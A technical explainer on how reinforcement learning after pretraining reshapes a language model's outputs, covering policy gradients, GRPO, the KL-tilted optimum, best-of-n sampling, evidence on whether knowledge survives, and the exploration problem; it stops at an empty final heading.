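# Why reinforcement learning after pretraining changes what a language model does without erasing what it knows

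## How a language model is pretrained and then trained on reward

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and considerable skill at tasks such as translation and arithmetic. Later stages, together called post-training, train it to answer questions, decline some requests and work through problems step by step. Many of these stages use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. RL can change a model's behaviour sharply, but most of the facts and skills from pretraining usually survive. Why this happens, and how far it holds, depends on what each kind of training optimizes.

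### Pretraining

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any run of tokens it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to minimise −log P(next token | preceding tokens), averaged over the corpus. When the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. Storing a fact lowers the loss wherever the fact helps predict the next token. The objective has no term for being helpful or for stopping once a question is answered.

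*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a pretrained model and a post-trained version of it continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI produced by post-training the same base model, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped. Both models contain the fact but use it differently.

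### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Post-training treats the model as a policy, π(y | x), which gives a probability distribution over whole outputs y for each prompt x. The base model, π₀, is the model before the post-training stage being discussed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data. Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by another model, and raise the probability of each answer token by token. They leave the prompt's own tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to answer users and not to imitate them. RL post-training has no example answers. The model samples its own, and a scorer returns a number r(x, y) for each. The two losses are:

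SFT: L = −E[log π(y | x)], with y taken from a dataset

RL: L = −E[r(x, y)], with y sampled from π

E stands for the average. In the RL loss the policy appears only through the sampling, and the score is a bare number with no slope to follow, so it is not obvious how to improve the parameters. The policy gradient solves this. For a given prompt the expected reward is the sum over all outputs of π(y | x) r(x, y). Its gradient involves ∇π, and since ∇π = π ∇log π, that gradient is again an average over the model's own samples:

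∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π

The algorithm samples some answers, finds the change in parameters that would make each one more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same term, ∇log π(y | x). So with rewards of 1 and 0 and no further refinements, the RL update amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled as the model changes.

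Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so practitioners subtract a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on that prompt. This leaves the average gradient alone, because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to one and a constant reward therefore pushes nowhere. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains an additional network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

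Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Like PPO, GRPO clips its updates so that one batch cannot move any token's probability very far. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO took a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and raised its scores on English and Chinese mathematics benchmarks by four to six percentage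 points.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a second network, the reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained to assign scores such that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point gap predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, with SFT on roughly ten thousand examples, a reward model fitted on 33,000 prompts, and then RL on 31,000 prompts. A reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and optimising a policy too strongly against it produces outputs that score well but read badly. RLHF therefore usually maximises the reward minus β times a measure of distance from π₀. The exact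 optimum is a tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalising.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. The Tülu 3 project coined the name in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous a few months later. By Lambert's figures, RL for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. RL's share of computing has grown a lot since then. Many RLVR runs drop the distance penalty because an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned score.

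Preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) use the same human comparisons as RLHF but train the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The distance in the RLHF penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

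The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, because the average is taken over P alone. Forward KL averages over the fixed distribution (the base model, the data or a teacher), and reverse KL averages over the model in training. For example, a base model might give a prompt's two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the trained model gives each 0.5. Forward KL is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, and reverse KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

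The two directions can differ much more than this. If training removes the rarer answer, reverse KL is only about 0.11 nats, but forward KL is infinite because the base model still gives an answer that the trained model never does. Forward KL penalises a model for losing answers, while reverse KL penalises it for adding new ones. SFT minimises forward KL from its dataset, up to a constant, whereas the penalty in RLHF is reverse KL from the base model.

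Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p and independent samples, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64. Using a measured success rate for p in this formula underestimates pass@k on average. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore proposed drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that this method still assumes independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

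Two models with the same average success rate on a benchmark can have different pass@k. A model that solves each of a hundred problems 5% of the time has a pass@64 of about 96%, while one that always solves five of them and never solves the rest stays at 5% however many samples it draws.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Someone could train a capable model to answer every question with "no comment" by giving it a reward of 1 for those words and 0 for anything else. The model would then score zero on every benchmark, but those scores wouldn't show whether it still knew the capital of France.

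A model that reward training has taught to say "no comment" instead of "Paris" may still know the answer. The layers that used to retrieve "Paris" could be working as before, with a small change near the output that overrides them, or the training may have destroyed their ability to retrieve it. The model's answers would look the same in both cases. There is some reason to expect the override, because once every answer in a GRPO group is "no comment", all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the weights, even if they still store the fact.

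A close experimental counterpart used SFT instead of RL. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small transformer on English and French passages and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. At that point its internal activity still differed between coherent French sentences and shuffled ones, and it recovered French at once when French was put back into the training data. The internal distinction faded only with longer training on English, and relearning French then became much slower.

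The same team worked out the cause using an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways and fine-tuning used only half of them. The model's use of the discarded expansions fell from one half to near zero, but its internal representations still encoded them as synonyms of the retained ones for orders of magnitude more steps. The time to suppress the behaviour varied with the inverse of the learning rate, as expected if a steady gradient drives the change. The time to lose the representations varied with the inverse square, as expected from random noise accumulating over the updates. A pull towards the original parameters could preserve the representations without slowing the suppression. These models were small, and in open coding models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between suppressing the behaviour and losing the representations appeared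 only in some cases. But on this evidence, the answer for the "no comment" model depends partly on how long training continued after it had worked.

### Testing whether knowledge survives

The most common evidence that knowledge survives RL is the score on tasks that the training did not target. If a model does RL on mathematics and its history results hold steady, its knowledge of history has presumably survived. A falling score is harder to interpret, because a wrong answer does not show whether the model lacks the fact or just cannot recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. They counted it as known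 only if the model usually got each of four differently worded questions right, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning step by step first. With such reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. A post-training stage that only made some facts harder to recall would therefore look like forgetting on an ordinary benchmark. The test for encoding also requires a model that is willing to answer, because a refusal does not show whether the fact is encoded.

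Sampling many answers tests whether a model can produce the right answer at all, not whether it does so reliably. This can reveal abilities that a single attempt hides, but it can also overestimate or underestimate what the model knows. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 99% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 16 samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models on about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct, yet a classifier reading the model's internal state ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Sampling alone would have missed this knowledge.

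That classifier is a probe, a simple model, in this case linear, trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues pair correct answers with plausible wrong ones, and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They can then compare the probe's scores with scores based on the model's output probabilities. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, because BMW makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Across the three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based measure, but the figure was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

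A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the answers from its training data, or detect the model's uncertainty instead of its knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the tested facts out of the probe's training and having it rank many answers to the same question. A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, and the network may not use the information that a probe can read. Luo and colleagues tested for use separately by measuring how well their model predicted English text that followed a French passage, and found that the model kept this ability, too, after it stopped writing French. Calderon and colleagues preferred to test behaviour, partly because they consider it an open question whether internal measures are reliable.

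The remaining approach is to try to bring the knowledge back quickly. Most of the work on this comes from unlearning, the attempt to delete chosen facts from a model after training. Sometimes a prompt is enough. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering supposedly deleted facts by emphasizing certain key words in the question, with no change to the weights. Brief training is more effective. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others. For information learned in pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method that had left the model's other abilities intact, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

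However, a prompt can give away the answer, and further training can teach it again. As a control, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes retraining the model on data that does not contain the target facts, then comparing it with a model that never learned them but had the same extra training. If training on a few ordinary answers about cooking made the "no comment" model name capitals again, but did not make a model that had never learned the capitals name them, the capitals must have been in the first model's weights throughout. This comparison is seldom available for large language models because it requires pretraining a second model without the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) ran it on much smaller networks that encode databases of facts. It found that even the control model, which was retrained without the facts, recovered some of them during the extra training,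 presumably by inferring them from related ones. Recovery is therefore evidence that facts survived only to the extent that it exceeds the control model's recovery.

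## How reward reweights the model's existing distribution

Researchers use probes and relearning tests to look for surviving knowledge after training, but the mathematics of RL post-training also gives a reason to expect beforehand that knowledge will survive. The optimum of the usual RLHF objective, called the tilted distribution, only rescales probabilities that the base model already assigns. This result is the basis for the common claim that RL "only reweights" what a model could already do. The claim is exact for the ideal solution but only approximate for a real training run.

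### The optimum of reward minus distance

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the base model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the base model, in units of reward per nat. To find the policy that maximises J, rewrite r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β), which has the same value, and merge the two sums:

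J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets added up to one. In general they don't, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. J therefore has exactly one maximum, at π = π*, the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and uses its last line to show that maximising J over a limited set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent, is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*) over that set, so RL with a KL penalty is an attempt to match a target distribution.

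### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a base model why the sky is blue, and the model has only four possible completions. Base models often follow a question with more questions, so the most likely completion does that and gets a reward of 0. Two short correct answers get a reward of 1 each, and a rare, well-explained answer gets 2.

| Completion | Base probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
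|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: another question | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| B: short answer | 0.30 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| C: short answer, other wording | 0.19 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| D: full explanation | 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, each point of reward multiplies a completion's weight by e, or about 2.72. The four weights become 0.50, 0.815, 0.516 and 0.074. They add up to Z = 1.906, and dividing each by Z gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25, each point multiplies the weight by e⁴, or about 54.6. The weights become 0.50, 16.4, 10.4 and 29.8, and add up to 57.1.

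B and C have the same reward, so their ratio stays at 30 to 19 whatever β is. In general, for any two outputs a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

When two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. If the rewards differ, the exponential multiplies that ratio, and a small β makes the change very large. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that such a low β effectively leaves a single solution.

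A fifth completion with a base probability of zero would stay at zero for any finite reward, because the tilt only multiplies the base probability. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, since every token gets some probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can raise the odds of an output by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An answer that starts at one in a million could reach about 2%.

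Lowering β moves the model further from the base model. Expected reward rises from 0.51 in the base model to 0.78 at β = 1 and 1.51 at β = 0.25, while the distance from the base model grows from 0.13 nats at β = 1 to 2.01 nats at β = 0.25. A policy that always gave completion D would get the full reward of 2, but its distance would be ln 100, or 4.61 nats. At β = 0.25, its objective would be 0.85, compared with 1.01 for the tilted distribution, so the optimum keeps some weight on the short answers.

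### Reward as evidence

The tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior is multiplied by a likelihood and renormalised to give a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In their cleanest case, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted policy is then the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose the base model produces one text with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.14 and 0.27, which renormalise to 0.34 and 0.66.

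An ordinary reward model's score can serve as evidence even though it is not the log-probability of any event. Under the preference formula for reward models, the odds that people prefer answer a to answer b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). At β = 1, the tilt therefore multiplies the base model's odds of a over b by these preference odds. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by the preference odds raised to the fourth power, as though four independent comparisons had all given the same evidence.

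On this reading, the KL penalty helps define the goal. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds more because of the penalty than because of reward maximisation. They reason that maximising reward alone degrades a language model, while methods that match a target distribution without RL work well. The reading also helps distinguish a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to a good one. However, it offers little help in choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

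### Pass/fail rewards

In RLVR the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the base model's success rate on a prompt. The tilt multiplies every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the odds of success grow by that factor and the correct answers keep their proportions. As β approaches zero, the success rate approaches 1, and the policy approaches the base model conditioned on success:

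π₀(y | correct) = π₀(y) / p for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones

The probability ratio between this policy and the base model is 1/p for every answer it gives, so its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p). A success rate of 25% costs ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, and a success rate of 1% costs 4.61. No other policy that always succeeds is as close. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

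KL(q ‖ π₀) = ln(1/p) + KL(q ‖ π₀(· | correct))

and the last term is zero only when q is the conditioned base model itself. If the 25% were spread evenly over 25 correct answers, a policy that always repeated one of them would lie 4.61 nats from the base model instead of 1.39.

Near-perfect success also requires a disproportionately large divergence from the base model. By Dymetman's formulas, raising the success rate from 25% to 90% takes 0.95 nats of KL divergence, and raising it from 90% to 100% takes another 0.44. The β that produces a given success rate depends on the base model's own success rate. Reaching 90% needs a β of about 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time and about 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. Two runs with the same β but different base models therefore have different targets.

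Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose the conditioned base model as an explicit training target because it removes wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Reverse KL to this target is infinite if the network gives any wrong answer a nonzero probability, so they use forward KL and divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL.

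### Best-of-n sampling

Reweighting does not require any training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from the base model, scores them and returns the best. If no two answers have the same reward, the probability of returning y is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that one base sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term covers the cases in which no sample beats y, and subtracting the second removes those in which every sample falls short of it.

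Best-of-n with n = 4 and ties broken at random gives the four completions about the sky probabilities of about 0.06, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.04. B and C again keep their ratio. But D's probability rises only to 0.04, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size. It can't multiply an output's probability by more than n, whereas the tilt at β = 0.25 multiplied D's probability by 52.

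With pass/fail rewards, best-of-n sampling produces the same distribution as tilting the model's distribution by reward, for some β. Best-of-n raises the chance of a correct answer from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is pass@n, but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct answers. For example, if the model succeeds 25% of the time, best-of-4 succeeds 68% of the time, which matches a tilt with a β of about 0.54.

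Researchers long used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them better, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing. In the example about the sky, the true value at n = 4 is 0.47 and the bound is 0.64. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that the n samples rarely include a repeat, which is often true of long answers. The bound grows slowly with n, so even a thousand samples give a divergence of at most 5.9 nats.

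Training can make the effect of best-of-n permanent. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly samples completions, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. It also adds a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, because repeated filtering can collapse the distribution much as reward maximisation does.

### Does reweighting mean that knowledge survives?

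Best-of-n leaves the weights untouched, so the model keeps all of its knowledge. RL may aim for the same output distribution, but it gets there by changing the weights, and the survival of knowledge then needs an argument. Beirami and colleagues state a short version, that a small KL divergence from the base model implies that its capabilities are largely intact. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

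1. RL post-training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model.
2. The optimum is the tilted distribution, which alters the base model's relative preferences only where rewards differ.
3. Training brings the network close to this optimum.
4. On prompts outside the training set, where no reward applies, the model behaves as before.
5. A model whose outputs stay so closely tied to those of the base model must still have the base model's knowledge.

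The tilted optimum is a theorem about objectives with a KL penalty, and many RLVR runs have no such penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system, drops it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, omits it because the two available GPUs could not hold the second copy of the network that the penalty requires.

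Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the base model. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces only that output, as Korbak and colleagues stress. This would hold even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. In the example about the sky, the probability of completion D would rise to 100%. With pass/fail rewards, every policy that always succeeds scores exactly 1, so the conditioned base model ties with a policy that repeats one memorised answer. The outcome then depends on the path training takes.

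Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for an idealised policy with one adjustable score per output. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the ratio between two outputs i and j changes as

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ

where A is the advantage. For two equally good answers the advantages are equal, so the commoner one gains on the other. Suppose two correct answers start at 0.30 and 0.19, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.51. Solving the equations numerically, by the time the success rate reaches 99% the correct answers stand at about 0.84 and 0.15. The tilted distribution would have kept them at 0.61 and 0.38.

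This collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues call it unavoidable under any algorithm. An algorithm that changed each output's log-probability in proportion to its advantage would preserve the ratio between equally rewarded answers. Ordinary gradient ascent on the scores makes that ratio drift because it multiplies each output's update by that output's probability. Under certain conditions, policy gradient provably finds a solution close to the base model even without a penalty.

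A very small KL penalty may change little. In the last example, matching the conditioned base model instead of always giving the more common correct answer lowers the KL divergence from the base model by 0.49 nats. At β = 0.001, that difference is worth 0.0005 of reward, which noise in the updates could easily outweigh. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a GRPO run on an arithmetic puzzle with the same β, in which the reward crashed to zero around step 900. This was one run at one setting, and the paper acknowledges that a stronger penalty might have delayed or prevented the crash.

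Even with a penalty, the network may be unable to represent the target. Dymetman built a toy case with three tokens and sequences of length three, in which a sequence passes if its last token equals its first. The base model passed about 35% of the time. The policy in training chose each token only from the one before it, so it could not use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, the best policy that gradient ascent found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The conditioned base model would have given about 49% to the other six passing sequences, which the policy almost never produced at either setting. Gradient ascent also collapsed at small β when the policy could represent the target exactly, so limited capacity was not the whole cause. A language model is far more flexible, but its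 answers are also far longer, and to match the conditioned distribution it must get the proportions right at every point where an answer could branch.

Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing in penalised RL comes from such failures. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the direction of the divergence. Training minimises KL(π ‖ π*), a reverse KL, which penalises the model only slightly for omitting outputs that the target contains. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is the problem. At a low β, small differences in reward make π* narrow, and even with equal rewards π* keeps the base model's imbalances, so a perfect optimiser would still produce little variety. Which explanation applies depends on the reward. With strictly pass/fail rewards, the target keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so any further narrowing among them must arise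 in training. When the reward also includes graded terms, such as a bonus for format or brevity, the target can be narrow too.

The derivation also treats each prompt separately, as if the policy could change its answers to one question and leave all others alone. A network uses the same weights for every prompt. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, write out the effect for two answers to the same prompt. A small step on answer j, with learning rate η, changes the log-probability of answer i by approximately

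η Aⱼ (∇log πᵢ · ∇log πⱼ)

Rewarding one answer also raises the probability of the other if the two gradients point in similar directions, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions. On a set of mathematics problems, rewarding a solution made others that used the same method more likely, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used different methods. The same expression holds for answers to different prompts, so rewarding a proof can change the probability of an answer about history.

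The KL penalty does not rule this out, because a training run computes it only on the prompts it samples. A run on mathematics has no term that ties the model's history answers to those of the base model. The penalty can still help indirectly by limiting how far the shared weights move. In *APO* (2025), which trained models that take both images and text, the model without a penalty did better on reasoning tasks for most of training, but the one with it consistently did better on general benchmarks.

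An exact tilt preserves the knowledge in the base model's outputs, because anyone who knew the reward and β could divide out the factor exp(r/β) and recover the base model's full distribution. Suppose the model that earns a reward of 1 for "no comment" starts by giving that reply 0.1% of the time when asked for the capital of France. At β = 0.1, the reply rises to about 96%, but "Paris" and "Lyon" keep their old ratio. Repeated sampling would therefore still reveal the model's preference for Paris.

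At β = 0.01, all the other answers together have a probability of around 10⁻⁴¹, so no training run would ever sample one. At the exact optimum, Paris is still more probable than Lyon by the same ratio, but no practical amount of sampling could reveal or correct an error in that ratio. Whether the model still favours Paris then depends on how the updates changed the weights that store the fact.

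## Why the pretrained model makes trial and error feasible

The tilted distribution depends on the reward of every possible output, but training uses only the rewards of the outputs the model samples. If the model never samples a good answer, training has nothing to reinforce. The base model therefore determines both the proportions among equally good answers and whether training finds a good answer within a practical number of attempts.

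### The size of the search

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and only one ten-token answer earns a reward. An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, so it produces that answer with probability 50,000⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. A program that drew a billion answers a second would need, on average, about 10²⁰ times the age of the universe to find it. Most questions have many acceptable answers, but even a trillion of them would raise the probability only to about 10⁻³⁵.

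Researchers ran into this problem before large language models existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used RL to train small networks to write headlines, translate German into English and caption images. They describe the benefit of ordinary supervised training in terms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. A good model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, compared with about 10,000 for a random model. At those perplexities, the typical probability of a ten-word sequence from the dataset is about 10⁻¹⁷ under the trained model and 10⁻⁴⁰ under the random one.

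When Ranzato and colleagues started RL from a random network, it never converged in a reasonable time, even though the reward gave partial credit for word overlap with a human reference. So they first trained the network on the reference texts, then applied RL to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole sentence. The translation score rose from 17.7 with supervised training alone to 20.7, and the headline score rose from 13.0 to 16.2.

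### Escaping a low success rate

A pretrained language model has a milder version of the same problem on prompts it rarely gets right, because it learns nothing from a GRPO group with no successes. With 16 samples per prompt, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in about 15% of its groups. A model that succeeds one time in a million needs about 62,500 groups to get one success.

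A low success rate would slow learning even if the algorithm knew the gradient exactly. Take a policy with two outcomes, success and failure, and give each an adjustable score, s and f. The softmax function turns the scores into a probability of success, p = eˢ/(eˢ + eᶠ). With a reward of 1 for success, the expected reward is p. Its slope is p(1 − p) with respect to s and −p(1 − p) with respect to f, so gradient ascent widens the gap between the scores at a rate of 2p(1 − p). Widening the gap by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

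dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

A rare success contributes little to the gradient, and its probability also changes little when its score changes, so the growth rate of p contains a factor of p². When p starts small, reaching 50% takes about 1/(2p) units of time. SFT on the correct answer has only one factor of p, dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)², because the data supply the answer even when the model is unlikely to produce it. Its time grows with the logarithm of 1/p. The table compares the two, measuring time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

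| Starting success rate | Chance of a success in 16 samples | Time to reach 50% with RL | Time to reach 50% with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 506 | 4.0 |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 500,000 | 7.4 |

With 16 samples, the extra weight that GRPO gives to a lone success helps the model escape a low success rate about four times faster, but the time needed still grows like 1/p once successes are rare. This calculation treats one prompt in isolation. Because all prompts share the same model parameters, training on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones, and a well-ordered set of problems can shorten the time considerably.

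### What a better search could save

A cleverer algorithm might not have to rely on lucky samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much any algorithm could improve on this. In their framework, the algorithm can only request samples from the model and rewards for answers it chooses. They count the two kinds of request separately because a sample takes only computing time, while a reward may require an expert's judgement. Each policy is the base model's distribution tilted by a weighted sum of d features of the answer. The algorithm has to learn the weights, which is like training only the last layer of a network.

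They measure the quality of the base model by a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer:

C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

In the earlier example about the sky, the tilt at β = 0.25 raised the probability of the full explanation from 1% to 52%, so C is 52. Informally, C is the number of base-model samples needed before a high-reward answer appears by chance.

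Foster and colleagues prove that, for the hardest problems of this kind with rewards that span a range of 1, an algorithm must either query the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of C, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²d/2). In the proof, the algorithm must find a single good answer that the base model rarely gives. It can sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C samples. It can also guess feature weights that would make the answer likely, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with d. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any tilted policy.

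The number of reward requests can stay low even when coverage is poor. An earlier method, XPO, needs a number that grows as d² whatever the coverage, but nobody knows how to carry out its optimisation step efficiently. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few rewards, and the amount of computation it requires is predictable. It first draws many pairs of answers from the base model and requests rewards only when the two differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. With d features, the number of such differences is limited, so the number of reward requests stays bounded however many samples the algorithm draws. It then estimates the feature weights, shifts the base model towards answers with high predicted reward, and requests rewards for some of those answers to improve the estimate. Where it has too little data to predict the reward, it leaves the base probabilities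 unchanged. The number of samples grows in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires, and even the finished policy needs about C base-model samples for each answer it gives.

These are worst-case results for a simple class of policies, and C can make long answers look harder to learn than they are. If the optimal policy only doubles the probability of the right token at each of 30 steps, C is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Foster and colleagues show that for an algorithm that explores token by token, the difficulty depends on coverage of individual tokens rather than whole answers, provided that a model of the same simple form can represent the optimal policy one token at a time.

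### Why next-token training provides coverage

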